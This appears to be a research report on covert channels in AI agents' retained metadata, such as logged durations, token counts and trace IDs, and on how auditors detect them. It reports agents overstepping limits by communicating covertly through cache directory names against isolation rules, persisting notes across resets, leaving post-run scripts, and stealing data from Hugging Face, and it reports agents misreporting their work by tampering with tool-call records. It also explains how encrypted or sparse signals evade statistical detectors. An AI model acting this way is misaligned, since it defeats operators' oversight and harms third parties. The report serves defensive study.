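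Two examples in the guide show how much the right limit on a covert channel's rate can vary. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops, each with 512 × 512 8-bit pixels. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second would take over three minutes to leak one image. In an hour it would leak at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the total, and an auditor would have plenty of time to notice. The National Computer Security Center concluded that this rate could be ignored, although it is 100,000 times the usual limit.

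In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys, each used for about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in less than 11 minutes, which leaves most of the eight hours to misuse it. The Center suggested a limit of 0.002 bits per second instead.

An agent may handle both kinds of data in one run. In a 10-megabyte software project, 400 bits is about 0.0005% of the code, which hardly matters, but the same project may contain a password or an access key. Similarly, in the satellite example, the Center noted that information about where the images came from might be more secret than the images.

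### Short messages

Moskowitz and Kang gave a more extreme example of why a low rate isn't enough. They described a noiseless channel with two symbols that gets slower each time someone uses it. The first symbol takes 1 tick, the second takes 2, the third takes 4, and so on. After *n* symbols, the sender has conveyed *n* bits in

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(*n* − 1) = 2^*n* − 1 ticks.

The average rate is therefore *n*/(2^*n* − 1), which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the channel's capacity is zero. But it still delivers 4 bits in 15 ticks without error.

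Zero capacity protects a long secret here, but not one that fits into 4 bits. A 64-bit key would take more than half a million years to send, even if a tick lasted only a microsecond.

In their other example, which is closer to an agent run, a channel delivers 100 bits perfectly in the first tick and only noise after that. Its capacity is also zero, because capacity is the rate a sender can sustain over unlimited time. The National Computer Security Center called channels that deliver a fixed amount and then stop *transient*. By this definition, the metadata from one finished run is a transient channel, whatever its rate was while the agent was working.

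Moskowitz and Kang proposed using a *small message criterion* alongside capacity. It specifies how short a message can be and still matter, and how quickly and accurately it has to arrive to be a threat. The people responsible for a system can make the criterion stricter when its data becomes more sensitive.

The 400 bits from the durations could hold three copies of a 128-bit key, so the reader could correct many errors by taking the majority value of each bit. They could also hold one copy of a 256-bit key, with 144 bits left for correcting errors. With as much noise as in the timing test, the 64 bits from one run wouldn't be enough for either key.

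A plan identifier needs much less space. If both runs can work out the same list of 1,000 possible plans, the first run needs only 10 bits to indicate which one to follow. Even the daily charge could carry that much. The 16 bits that remained after noise and the demands of the task could identify one plan out of 65,000. Even one bit can be enough for the strategic senders that Schroeder de Witt describes.

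The time limit also changes when the channel is a log. In the key example, the leak's speed mattered because the key soon expired. A later run may be able to read a log for months, so the time limit is how long the secret stays useful or how long the operator keeps the record, whichever is shorter. An eight-hour key expires long before a 180-day retention period ends, but a plan or a permanent password may still be useful then.

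How accurate a message must be depends on what the reader can do with a damaged copy. If a 128-bit key has five wrong bits, there are only about 265 million ways to choose those five, so a computer that can test keys could recover the right one by trying them all. But if the message is a number that identifies a plan, one wrong bit makes it identify a different plan.

An operator could write a criterion for agents in the same form, such as "no run may leave more than 8 bits that a later run can read with 90% accuracy at any time in the next 180 days." The example run would fail even if the operator kept only the total tool time, unless noise or the task reduced its 9 bits further.

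Recent designs still tend to aim for a low rate. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, accepts that nobody can remove covert channels completely and tries to reduce them to "low-bandwidth, modelable, and monitorable residual risks". This is a sensible way to protect a customer database, but it protects a password less well unless the system also limits the total number of bits.

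### Bits per run and per retention period

Carrara and Adams (2016), in *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, distinguish two kinds of system that need different measures. Security fails in a *continuous-source* system if a channel can carry information at a high enough rate, and in a *fixed-source* system if a channel can carry a small, fixed amount. They argue that the usual measure, based on Shannon's capacity, is particularly unsuitable for fixed-source systems.

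An agent with access to a key or a choice of plans belongs with the fixed-source systems, so the operator can compare bits per run directly with the length of the secret. Bits per second also depend on how long the run lasts. If the agent waited another two hours for a slow test, the average rate from its 200 durations would halve, although the log would contain the same message.

Several runs can leave more information in their metadata than one run can. The National Computer Security Center calls channels *aggregated* when the sender and receiver use several values as a group. In serial aggregation they use the values one after another, and in parallel aggregation several senders and receivers use them at once. Adding the separate rates gives a simple estimate for the parallel case. The US criteria didn't require developers to consider aggregation, though the Center recommended doing so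 when analysing the threat in a particular setting.

Suppose an operator runs the example agent 20 times a day. The runs leave 8,000 bits in the log whether they happen all at once or are spread over the whole day. If they happen at once, their durations together carry up to 1.1 bits per second, which is over the higher of the old limits. If they are spread over the day, the average is 0.093 bits per second, which is low enough to ignore under the old policy.

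If the operator keeps the logs for 180 days, they cover 3,600 runs at any time, and the durations of those runs can hold up to 1.44 million bits. This is 180 kilobytes, about the size of a short novel when compressed. With only 16 usable bits per run, the total is still 57,600 bits, or 7.2 kilobytes. The 180 daily charges hold much less, about 1,800 bits regardless of the number of runs.

These totals hold only if each run sends different information. Twenty copies of an agent with the same instructions and the same secret might all write the same message, which would make it more reliable without making it longer. To send one long message, they would have to divide it between them. In the older literature, the senders arranged this through ordinary permitted messages to one another, and a team of agents with a shared coordinator could do the same. Separate runs with no contact would find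 it harder, unless each could work out which part to send from something such as a run number.

The older parallel channels worked best when every sender and receiver ran at the same time on different processors. With a log, the senders can finish weeks apart. A shorter retention period limits how many parts are available at once. Cutting retention from 180 days to 30 would reduce the maximum from 1.44 million bits to 240,000, but each run could still leave 400 bits for the next one to read.

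## Have AI systems stored or sent hidden information this way?

Several studies show that language models can hide information in text when told to. There is less evidence that they do it without instructions, and very little that they have done it in retained metadata. The closest case is probably from July 2026, when agents at OpenAI left one another tens of thousands of messages, mostly in the directory names of a software cache.

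### Hiding information on instruction

In the implicit-memory experiments by Salem and colleagues, people told or trained the models to hide state in their answers. Other researchers have run similar tests with single messages. According to *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), Motwani and colleagues showed in 2024 that models can hide information in ordinary text when prompted to. Zolkowski and colleagues then showed that models can do this without being given a code, a form of help that the earlier tests had provided.

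An attacker can also train a model to hide information in its output. *Your Model Is Leaking* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of hiding data in a model's output, including some in which the attacker fine-tunes the model so that natural-looking answers carry sensitive text from its input. One of the methods compared carries 32 bits per answer, so four answers could hold a 128-bit key.

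These studies are strong evidence that models can hide information in words, but in all of them a person decided that the model should hide something.

### Hiding information without instructions

Dineen and colleagues gave pairs of agents a reason to share a secret without telling them to share it. The sender had instructions to keep the secret confidential, but the pair scored only when the receiver acted on it. Over repeated rounds, some pairs learned to pass on the secret in ordinary-looking messages. Two companies whose agents work towards a common goal could create the same conflict by accident.

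In July 2026, OpenAI agents opened a forbidden communication channel during a test that was not designed to study communication. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to break into software through a specified vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of them communicated. OpenAI gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

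The agents made little effort to disguise what they wrote. Most of the messages were in abbreviated English, and anyone who opened the cache could have read them. METR found only rare and weak signs that the agents had reasoned about how to avoid detection by people. However, METR had to rely on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The reviewing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR warns that their summaries may have been too charitable.

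There is good evidence that agents will communicate against the rules when nobody has asked them to. The evidence that they will disguise their messages is weaker, because it comes from games that rewarded them for leaking information. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the OpenAI agents' behaviour.

### Messages in a package cache

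The practice began during training. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarises a talk OpenAI gave about the incident. In May, an agent that was missing a file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. It left the note in Artifactory, the internal repository from which OpenAI's agents installed software packages. Other agents came across notes like this while browsing the repository's file listings and started adding their own.

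OpenAI deleted the messages in early July by switching to a fresh copy of Artifactory. The ExploitGym agents started running on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours some of them were leaving messages again. The switch had removed whatever earlier agents had stored, but agents could still write and read new messages the same way.

All the agents used the same copy of Artifactory, which caches what it downloads, so an agent could see which packages other agents had recently fetched. This was a side channel, since those agents were only installing software. One agent then discovered that it could create directories in the cache with only the permissions it needed to install packages. Its reasoning included the line "Could communicate via cache names!" It created a directory whose name was a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had exchanged over a thousand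 messages.

OpenAI's policy was to keep the agents apart, so this was a covert channel under the 1993 guide's definition, even though the messages were easy to read. It was a storage channel in which the sender wrote words into a name, and the receiver listed the names and read them.

Each name could hold only a little text, so agents split larger files across many entries. METR identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, an average of about 179 per file. Capping the length of a field does little to limit the total data stored if an agent can create unlimited records.

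Some agents also set the "property" fields attached to cache entries. Others asked Artifactory for pages with made-up names on an outside website, and Artifactory stored the names in its cache. This method is probably the closest to writing in a log, because the message was in the record of a request. Many web servers log the address of every request they receive, so an agent with a log-search tool could read a made-up address there.

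Artifactory kept the cache to deliver packages, not to record what agents did, so it was not telemetry. But the names, properties and requested addresses remained after the runs that wrote them had ended, and logs contain the same kinds of descriptive fields.

Most of this activity was signalling between agents running at the same time, but some of it was closer to memory. The agents' containers sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. According to METR, agents "seemingly" began to back up their notes there so that the notes would survive a reset. METR's wording is cautious, so this is weaker evidence than the thousands of direct exchanges. The behaviour still fits the definition of covert memory well, because an agent stored information outside itself, in a place its operator had not provided for the purpose, and could read it after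 losing its own copy.

Information also passed from one run to another. The agent that started the main board later sent its research notes to a second agent, which had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Information could also pass from one model to another. According to Willison, on June 11 OpenAI began training a new model that had access to Artifactory and could use messages from earlier models. This is much faster than waiting for a developer to train the next model on old transcripts.

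A few agents arranged to send signals after their own runs had ended. They left behind scripts that would post to the board when the scoring program opened a certain file. In the earliest successful cases, the message showed only that some program had opened the file, so it carried about one bit of information.

The agents also tampered with the records of their own tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, mostly in small tests, so operators can't assume that a runtime's records are accurate.

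### The theft from Hugging Face

About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring program worked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16 before the company knew which model was responsible, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face's later *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* reconstructs 17,613 actions taken between July 9 and July 13. Fortune (2026) reported that most of these actions failed. OpenAI confirmed in its technical report that its models had carried out the intrusion during internal cybersecurity tests, and called their actions unintended.

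The attack was mostly ordinary data theft. For example, one agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return unrelated files, and many others used the same trick to download private datasets. They were copying information already on someone else's computers and had no need to store anything there for a later run.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent investigation based on public evidence, found that agents took some of the data out through DNS requests. Computers send these requests to look up the addresses of websites, and a network that blocks most outgoing traffic may still allow them. A DNS request can carry data in the name being looked up, so it is a covert channel, though the agents used it here for theft.

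Error messages can serve the same purpose. An attacker's code can make a program fail with an exception (the program's report of what went wrong) that contains encoded stolen data. Monitoring software often saves exceptions, so the data may still be in the log long after the attack. If the attacker collects the error message directly, the stored copy is only evidence of the theft. It becomes a storage channel if a later run finds and decodes it.

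The message board incident involved both data theft and signalling, in separate steps. METR reports that agents obtained several private database records and private repositories from Hugging Face, then shared them on the board.

### Stored activations

The most direct experiment on retained metadata used a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Some organisations save some of these numbers so that engineers or auditors can inspect how the model behaved.

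Li and colleagues describe a healthcare provider that uses a model to write up consultations on computers with no outside connection. An internal label marks patients who belong to a restricted clinical trial. The label doesn't appear in the prompts, the answers or the ordinary logs. A malicious plug-in in the runtime can read the label but can't send it anywhere, so it encodes the label in small changes to the model's activations. The provider's recorder saves the altered activations, and the file leaves the building as part of an approved audit. Anyone with the matching decoder can then recover the label.

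The decoder recovered the right label 91% to 100% of the time on nine of the eleven models the researchers tested. The changes had little effect on what the models wrote, and the detectors the researchers tried did little better than guessing. If there were 16 possible labels, each would carry 4 bits.

The experiment shows that a diagnostic record can have the right format, come from trusted recording software and still carry a hidden message. But the malicious plug-in wrote the message, and the model had no part in choosing it. The attacker also knew in advance which activations the recorder would save, and had prepared the decoder on an identical model. We therefore can't infer from these results whether a model could deliberately control its own activations. The attack also works only where untrusted code can alter the activations and someone keeps them.

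### Trace IDs, timings and bills

None of these cases involved a message in a trace ID, a duration, a token count or a bill.

One of the agents at OpenAI used timing to find out when containers reset. It set up a script that posted regular updates to the board, and when the updates stopped, the other agents could tell roughly when the reset had happened. This was an agent measuring its surroundings rather than a covert timing channel, because nobody had timed the reset to send a message.

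METR's investigation would also have had trouble finding a timing signal. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate those. Most of the transcripts they received came from a search for the name of the main message board, which would have missed agents that communicated only through some other field and never used the board. Finding no such case in the July incident is therefore only weak evidence that none occurred.

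The evidence for retained metadata as a whole consists of one real incident, with readable text in descriptive fields, and one laboratory attack in which people supplied both the message and the code. The use of the numerical fields that operators find hardest to remove is so far only theoretical.

### Would two copies of a model choose the same code?

Two runs of the same model have identical weights, so they may make the same choices without communicating. Dineen and colleagues tested how far this goes by asking fresh senders and fresh receivers, separately, to match four values with four messages. They measure the agreement between the two as

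J = (1/*K*) Σ*s* Σ*m* q_S(*m*|*s*) q_R(*s*|*m*).

Here *K* is the number of values, q_S(*m*|*s*) is the probability that the sender uses message *m* for value *s*, and q_R(*s*|*m*) is the probability that the receiver takes *m* to mean *s*. J is the chance that the receiver gets a random value right. It equals 1 if both always use the same matching. If each picks one of the 24 possible matchings at random, J averages 0.25, and the chance that they pick the same one is about 4%.

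With sentences about the weather, the senders and receivers favoured the same order, and a fresh receiver identified every value before any feedback. But when the researchers gave the sender a conflicting order, a fresh receiver got every value wrong, even though the sender's messages were perfectly distinct in both cases. A log could likewise contain a clear signal that a later copy of the same model always misreads.

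Shared expectations gave agents a head start when the messages were about the weather or times of day. When the messages were about compass directions or inspection reports, the agents did no better early on than a simple strategy that starts with no preferences and rules out matchings as it learns. Senders and receivers had agreed completely on the compass code when the researchers questioned them separately, yet they started the game well short of perfect accuracy, which shows that two copies can agree on a code when asked directly and still fail to use it in the same way.

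In the weather game, feedback corrected the conflicting order by the eighth round. An agent that loses its memory after every run can't learn from feedback this way. When the researchers cleared the receiver's history throughout a related game, accuracy fell almost to chance. Clearing only the sender's history reduced accuracy less, partly because the sender kept choosing the same sentence for one of the values. This suggests that the reader's memory matters more than the writer's. An operations agent that keeps notes on hundreds of runs might learn the habits of an agent that remembers nothing, if something told it when its guesses were right.

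The July incident offers some less controlled evidence. The agent that set up the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier, so agents had the same idea at least twice in one day. METR also noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models and had similar tasks.

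The agents agreed less well on details. When the board became crowded, two agents separately thought of creating a personal directory for replies, which one called a mailbox and the other an inbox. The second agent then tried to answer a colleague by writing to the colleague's inbox, which did not exist. Agents that can read English recover easily from a mismatch like this, and the inbox convention soon spread because others could see and copy it. With a numerical code, a small disagreement could make the whole message unreadable.

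Success with text may not carry over to timings or counts for other reasons too. In the games, the sender picked one of four sentences and the receiver got exactly that sentence. An agent can't control a duration that precisely. It has more control over its token count, but it usually doesn't see the count while writing, so it may not know which value it has sent.

Sentences also carry associations that models learn from human writing. Most models, like most people, would rank a thunderstorm as worse than a clear sky. A count of 4,812 tokens has few such associations. Numbers do have an order, so two runs might both treat a larger count as standing for a later item on a list, but they would still need to agree on the list, the field, and the range of counts for each item.

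Finally, the receiver in each game knew that there was a value to guess and which message to look at. An agent that finds 200 durations in a log on a later run has no particular reason to think any of them is a message.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could give one run of a model one of *K* possible values to convey and let it choose how to carry out an ordinary task. A second run of the same model would see only the logged durations and token counts, and would guess the value without feedback. The researchers could repeat the test with logs from unrelated runs as a control. If the guesses were right more often than 1 time in *K* with the real logs but not with the control logs, the two runs would have found a shared code in the numbers.

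## Can auditors find such signals in the logs?

An agent that signals through retained metadata leaves its message in the audit record. The operator keeps the same values that a later run would read, so an auditor who works out the code a year later can still decode every entry that remains. This is an advantage over auditing older computers. In the Unix directory channel, the message disappears as soon as the sender changes the directory again, and an auditor can recover it only if the system recorded each change.

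It is much easier to keep a message in a log than to recognise it there. In 1993 the National Computer Security Center set out what an audit of covert channels must achieve, and most of the difficulties it described also apply to agents.

### What an audit trail can show

The Center treats auditing as a deterrent. The system leaves a known channel open, but users know that an auditor would notice if they used it. For this to work, the audit has to identify each use of the channel, along with the sender and the receiver, and nobody must be able to get around it. It also has to avoid false alarms, because too many of them make covert use impossible to tell from ordinary activity. (It isn't clear that the threat of discovery would deter an agent that remembers nothing after its run.)

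Even a complete audit trail doesn't normally reveal the message, because a sender can encrypt it first and encrypted data looks like random noise. According to the Center, an auditor can't tell from the trail alone whether a sender is leaking information or just sending noise. Only constant streams of 0s or 1s are certainly noise.

Innocent and covert use also involve the same operations. On Xenix, for example, opening a file changes the system's table of open files and also shows whether that table is full. Shieh lists two operations that can both alter and view this table. An auditor who sees a program open a file therefore can't tell whether it was sending a signal, receiving one or just opening the file. An agent's log search is just as ambiguous because it both views and alters durations.

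The Center says an auditor needs a record of each operation that altered or viewed the shared value to find every use of a channel. Audit records at the time listed the program, the object, the type of event and whether it succeeded, but not the shared value. Agent telemetry, by contrast, tends to store the values in detail but may not record which later runs read them, especially if a run read them indirectly through a remaining budget. Without that information, an auditor might find a sender but is unlikely to find the receiver.

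In *Auditing the use of covert storage channels in secure systems*, Shieh and Gligor (1990) argued that systems designed to meet only the minimum US audit requirement would miss many uses of covert channels. They built an audit tool for Secure Xenix, which had been in operation since July 1989. In their experiments, it detected all use of covert storage channels without raising false alarms. Shieh and Gligor (1996) later described an audit system made up of a mechanism that collects more detailed records and a program that analyses them.

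This result is encouraging, but Xenix was probably an easier case. Many of its channels work by using up a resource, such as the space in a table, and the resulting errors are rare in normal use. Token counts and durations change in every agent run, so an auditor has no rare event to look for and has to test statistically whether the values themselves are unusual.

### Cachin's measure of detectability

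Cachin proposed a way to measure how detectable a hidden message is, which Ker (2010) explains in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*. Let P(*x*) be the probability that a normal record has the value *x*, and Q(*x*) the probability once the sender has altered the records. The *relative entropy* between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(*x*) log₂ [P(*x*) / Q(*x*)].

It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

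Relative entropy limits every possible test. A test turns a record into one of two results, "alarm" or "no alarm", and no such processing can make the two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. If α is the rate of false alarms and β is the rate of missed signals, then

α log₂ [α/(1 − β)] + (1 − α) log₂ [(1 − α)/β] ≤ D(P‖Q).

Suppose an agent normally repeats a tool call in 10% of its steps, but a signalling agent does so in 20%. The relative entropy is 0.053 bits per step. An auditor who sees one step and accepts a 1% false alarm rate can't detect more than about 6% of signalling agents, whatever test they use. But if the steps are independent, the relative entropy grows to 10.6 bits over 200 steps, and an auditor who counts the repeated calls would catch about 96% of signalling runs at the same false alarm rate.

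Counting doesn't help with random identifiers. A trace ID has 128 bits, and if the runtime draws it uniformly at random, each possible value has probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Now suppose an agent could replace it with 128 bits of encrypted text that is equally random. Each value still has probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so every ratio in the formula is 1, every logarithm is 0, and

D(P‖Q) = 0.

The inequality then requires 1 − β = α, so any test raises an alarm on altered records exactly as often as on normal ones. More records wouldn't improve the test. The output of ordinary encryption isn't perfectly uniform, but an auditor without the key has no practical way to exploit the difference.

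All this depends on the normal identifiers being truly random. *IP Covert Timing Channels*, a set of lecture slides by Small, describes a scheme that hid data in the last few bits of the timestamps on internet traffic. Its designers encrypted the data to make it look random, but those bits are normally less random than that, so the hidden data was too random. If normal identifiers contain a date or a counter, a random substitute could stand out in the same way. A repeated identifier could also reveal a substitution.

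### The square-root law

In theory, a sender that knows exactly how normal records vary can match that variation perfectly, and the amount of information it can hide then grows in proportion to the number of records. Most senders don't know this, so the amount they can hide grows only with the square root of the amount of data available to hide it in.

In the simplest version that Ker proves, a log has *n* independent entries, each 0 or 1. A normal entry is 1 with probability *p*. The sender uses about *m* of the entries for a message, and these are 1 with a different probability, *q*. As the log grows:

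- If *m* grows faster than √*n*, a detector can become as accurate as the auditor likes.
- If *m* grows more slowly than √*n*, every detector eventually does little better than guessing.

The message changes the expected number of 1s by *m*(*q* − *p*), while chance variation in that number has a standard deviation of √(*np*(1 − *p*)). The change is proportional to *m* and the chance variation to √*n*, so a message that takes up a fixed share of the log will eventually stand out as the log grows.

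For example, suppose each duration is either short or long, and 10% are normally long, but half of those carrying the message are long. If *m* of the *n* durations carry the message, it raises the expected number of long durations by one standard deviation when *m* = 0.75√*n*. In one run with 200 durations, *m* is about 11. An operator who runs the agent 20 times a day and keeps logs for 180 days has 720,000 durations, and *m* is about 640, so the message is only 60 times as long in a log 3,600 times as large. An auditor who counted the long durations and accepted a 1% false alarm rate would detect a shift of this size only about 9% of the time.

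The same 180 days of durations could hold up to 1.44 million bits if the agents didn't have to avoid detection, so the need to stay hidden could restrict a long message far more than the channel's capacity does. It restricts a short message much less, since a 10-bit plan identifier would fit within the 11 entries from a single run.

The law also rests on several assumptions:

- The sender's model of normal data is wrong in some way that persists. A language model may be an unusually well-informed sender when it hides a message in text, because it generates the normal text itself. It probably knows much less about how its durations vary.
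- The auditor knows exactly what normal data looks like. Another of Ker's papers, *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), finds a parallel to the law when the auditor's knowledge is imperfect too.
- Normal entries follow a stable pattern. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved the law for data in which each entry can depend on the one before, but the pattern of dependence must stay the same and the sender's changes must be independent of each other. An operator who changes models or gives agents new tasks breaks that stability.
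- The auditor combines the evidence from all the records. In 2010, Ker listed good ways of combining evidence from many separate objects as an unsolved practical problem.

The experimental support for the law comes from digital images. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker, Pevný and colleagues hid data using three methods and tried to detect it using four, and the results closely followed the law. Agent logs might behave differently. The law also doesn't give a safe limit for any particular log, because the constant in front of √*n* depends on how far the sender's changes depart from normal.

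### Tests for timing channels

Researchers have tested statistical detectors on network traffic, where a sender can hide a message in the gaps between packets. Cabuk, Brodley and Shields published two tests in 2004, which Small's slides reproduce. Their *regularity test* relies on the fact that normal traffic speeds up and slows down, while a simple covert channel keeps using the same few gaps. The auditor divides the packets into windows and calculates the standard deviation σ of the gaps in each one. The score is

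regularity = standard deviation of |σ*i* − σ*j*| / σ*i* over all pairs of windows *i* < *j*.

A low score means that the windows vary by similar amounts, which is suspicious.

Cabuk and colleagues compared their own covert channel with recorded traffic from the NZIX-II collection and with artificial traffic that the US defence research agency DARPA released in 1999. Each sample had 2,000 packets. With windows of 100 packets, the covert channel scored 4.63 on average, while the normal types of traffic scored between 16 and 62. The test detected the simple channel every time with no false alarms, but it failed when the sender disguised the pattern.

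The other test measures how many of the gaps are nearly identical. It also caught every simple channel, but with most settings it wrongly flagged 10% of normal traffic. Each type of normal traffic had only ten samples, so 10% is a single sample.

In *Detecting Covert Timing Channels*, Gianvecchio and Wang (2007) used far more data, with 12 gigabytes of traffic records from a campus network and 79 gigabytes from the University of North Carolina. They established what was normal from 10 million packets of each of two traffic types, then tried four tests on three covert channels. The first was the simple channel from 2004. The second, a *replay channel*, reuses gaps from real traffic, so the gaps have realistic lengths but appear in the wrong order. The third, *JitterBug*, is a device attached to a keyboard that leaks what someone types by delaying keystrokes by up to 20 milliseconds.

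Gianvecchio and Wang's *entropy test* measures how often gaps of each length occur. It sorts the gaps into 65,536 bins, chosen so that a normal gap is equally likely to fall into any of them. A covert channel makes some bins too full and others too empty, which lowers the entropy.

Their *conditional entropy test* looks at the order instead. It uses just five bins and asks how well the previous gaps predict the next one. Long patterns cause a problem here, because a pattern that appears only once seems perfectly predictable. The test corrects for this by calculating

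CCE(*m*) = CE(*m*) + *u*(*m*) × H(1),

where CE(*m*) is the estimated uncertainty about the last gap in a pattern of length *m*, *u*(*m*) is the share of patterns that appear only once, and H(1) is the entropy of a single gap. It then takes the lowest value over all lengths. Normal web traffic scored 1.96 on average and the replay channel 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.32 for gaps in random order.

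The table gives the share of covert samples that each test detected when Gianvecchio and Wang set the false-alarm rate at 1%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to compare two distributions by the largest gap between them.

| Test | Simple channel | Replay channel | JitterBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 100% | 2% | 1% |
| Regularity | 49% | 4% | 2% |
| Entropy | 100% | 2% | 100% |
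| Conditional entropy | 100% | 100% | 4% |

The regularity test did badly mainly because normal traffic varies so much. In the comparison with the simple channel, normal samples scored an average of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 23, which means many of them also scored low.

No single test caught all three channels, but the two entropy tests together did. An auditor who used both might have to accept a false alarm rate of up to 2%, because each test can raise its own false alarms. Gianvecchio and Wang acknowledge that a sender could adapt to either test, probably by sending less information.

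### Is there a normal latency to compare with?

These tests need a stable baseline, which the response times of language models probably don't provide. Response times depend on how much the model reasons, how busy the provider is and whether the prompt is cached. Providers can also change their hardware or update a model, and an auditor who kept the old baseline could then get false alarms from ordinary runs.

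An auditor also has much less data than Gianvecchio and Wang, whose samples had 2,000 packets. The example agent run has 200 tool calls, so an auditor would have to combine ten runs, possibly from ten different tasks, to get a sample of the same size. At 4,000 calls a day, collecting 10 million durations for a baseline would take nearly seven years, and the operator would surely have changed models by then.

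An operator can remove some of the variation by comparing only similar calls, such as those to the same tool, on the same model, with inputs of similar size. Recording queue time separately from working time would also help. But each added criterion leaves fewer records in each group, and the variation that comes from the task remains, which is the part the agent can most easily influence.

The network results therefore justify trying entropy tests on agent logs, but they don't show that the tests would work there. An operator could test this by having test agents encode known random messages in their logged durations, then running the detectors on those logs and on normal logs from the same weeks.

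### Ten signals in a million runs

Even a very accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if signals are rare. Suppose an operator has logs from one million runs, ten of which contain a signal. The test catches 99% of signalling runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will raise about

10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 true alerts

and

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000 false alerts.

Only about one alert in a thousand is real. If an investigator spends ten minutes on each alert, checking them all will take nearly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work. Even then, they may not recognise the real ones, because the messages could be encrypted.

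Catching 100% of the signals instead of 99% would barely change the share of alerts that are real. The false-alarm rate matters much more, and it would have to fall to about one in 100,000 before half the alerts were real. An operator would need to test about 300,000 normal runs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. By comparison, Gianvecchio and Wang ran each of their tests on 100 samples of each kind.

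A second test with the same accuracy would cut the false alerts to about 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. The mistakes would probably overlap, since an unusual task could trigger false alerts in both. Checking which records a later run read might be more useful. If later runs looked up only 1% of the flagged records, an investigator could start with about 100 alerts instead of 10,000. This requires a reliable record of what each run read.

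The small operator, with 20 runs a day, would get about 36 false alerts in 180 days, or one every five days, and could investigate them all.

### Checking where an identifier came from

A *provenance check* determines who produced a value. The runtime could calculate each identifier from a secret key, the run number and the step number, using a standard cryptographic function whose output looks random. An auditor with the key could then repeat the calculation and compare the results. If an agent had substituted its own 128-bit trace ID, the chance of a match would be 2⁻¹²⁸. The check would catch even a substitution that, by Cachin's measure, no statistical test can detect. More simply, the runtime could keep a protected list of every identifier it issues.

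This also largely avoids the problem of rare signals. A genuine identifier always matches, so false alarms come only from software faults and from identifiers that another system passed on, as W3C's Trace Context standard allows. The operator can investigate both and list the systems it accepts identifiers from.

The agent must not be able to read the key or edit the list. This is a serious concern because some of OpenAI's agents tampered with the records of their own tool calls. Digitally signing each finished record would show whether anyone changed it later, but that wouldn't be enough, because the runtime might have signed an identifier that the agent supplied.

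Provenance checks work only for values that the runtime alone should choose. A check can prove that the runtime measured a duration of 373 milliseconds, but not that the agent had an innocent reason for taking that long. The same is true of token counts and charges. Auditors still have to rely on statistics for these values.

An outsider has a harder job than the operator's own auditor. In November 2018, members of W3C's Privacy Interest Group discussed the Trace Context standard and asked, among other things, whether external parties could confirm or audit that its identifiers carry no meaning. Doty (2020) returned to this question in a follow-up review, shortly after the first version of the standard became a W3C Recommendation. He noted that the standard requires identifiers to be globally random, explains why, and mentions ways for recipients to try to audit that randomness.

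Testing identifiers for randomness would reveal only some of these signals. It would expose a tracing company that put customer numbers directly into its identifiers, but not one that encrypted them first. Honest companies can follow the randomness requirement, but outsiders can't confirm that they have.

An operator could let outsiders check the identifiers by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the secret key before the runs and giving auditors the key afterwards. The auditors could recalculate every identifier and use the fingerprint to confirm that the operator hadn't switched keys. The operator would have to keep the key secret until the runs were over, since anyone who had it could predict the identifiers.

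The `tracestate` header is harder to audit because vendors put their own data in it. Doty pointed out that the standard seemed contradictory about whether vendors could change this data. Vendors that were very sensitive about personal information could remove values they didn't recognise, but vendors were also not supposed to alter the field, because doing so would stop different tracing systems from working together. A provenance check could confirm which vendor wrote an entry, but an outsider still couldn't tell what the entry meant.

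## How can identifiers and logged fields be made safe to keep?

Auditors look for signals after an agent has left them. An operator can also change how the runtime picks, cleans and shares the values it logs, so that an agent can put less information into those values or a later run can't read them. Designers of secure operating systems faced an early version of this problem with process identifiers, the numbers that Unix-like systems give to running programs.

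Most of these systems numbered programs consecutively as they started. A receiver could start two programs a moment apart and compare their numbers. If the numbers were consecutive, nobody had started a program in between, so a sender could convey one bit by starting a program or not. The National Computer Security Center put the capacity of this channel at 10 to 500 bits per second on most systems. The lower figure is 100 times the rate its policy allowed designers to ignore.

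The remedy was to pick each new number at random from the unused ones, so that the gap between two numbers carries no information. According to the Center, this can make the covert channel's capacity negligible if the numbers are random enough, with almost no effect on performance. The same applies to other identifiers that a system assigns.

If an agent runtime numbers its runs 1, 2, 3, an agent can signal to later runs by starting helper agents, which advances the counter. Random run IDs would remove the count from the identifier. But a later run that can list the log entries can still count them, so random IDs fully block the signal only when that run can see nothing except its own ID.

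### Random identifiers that the agent can't retry

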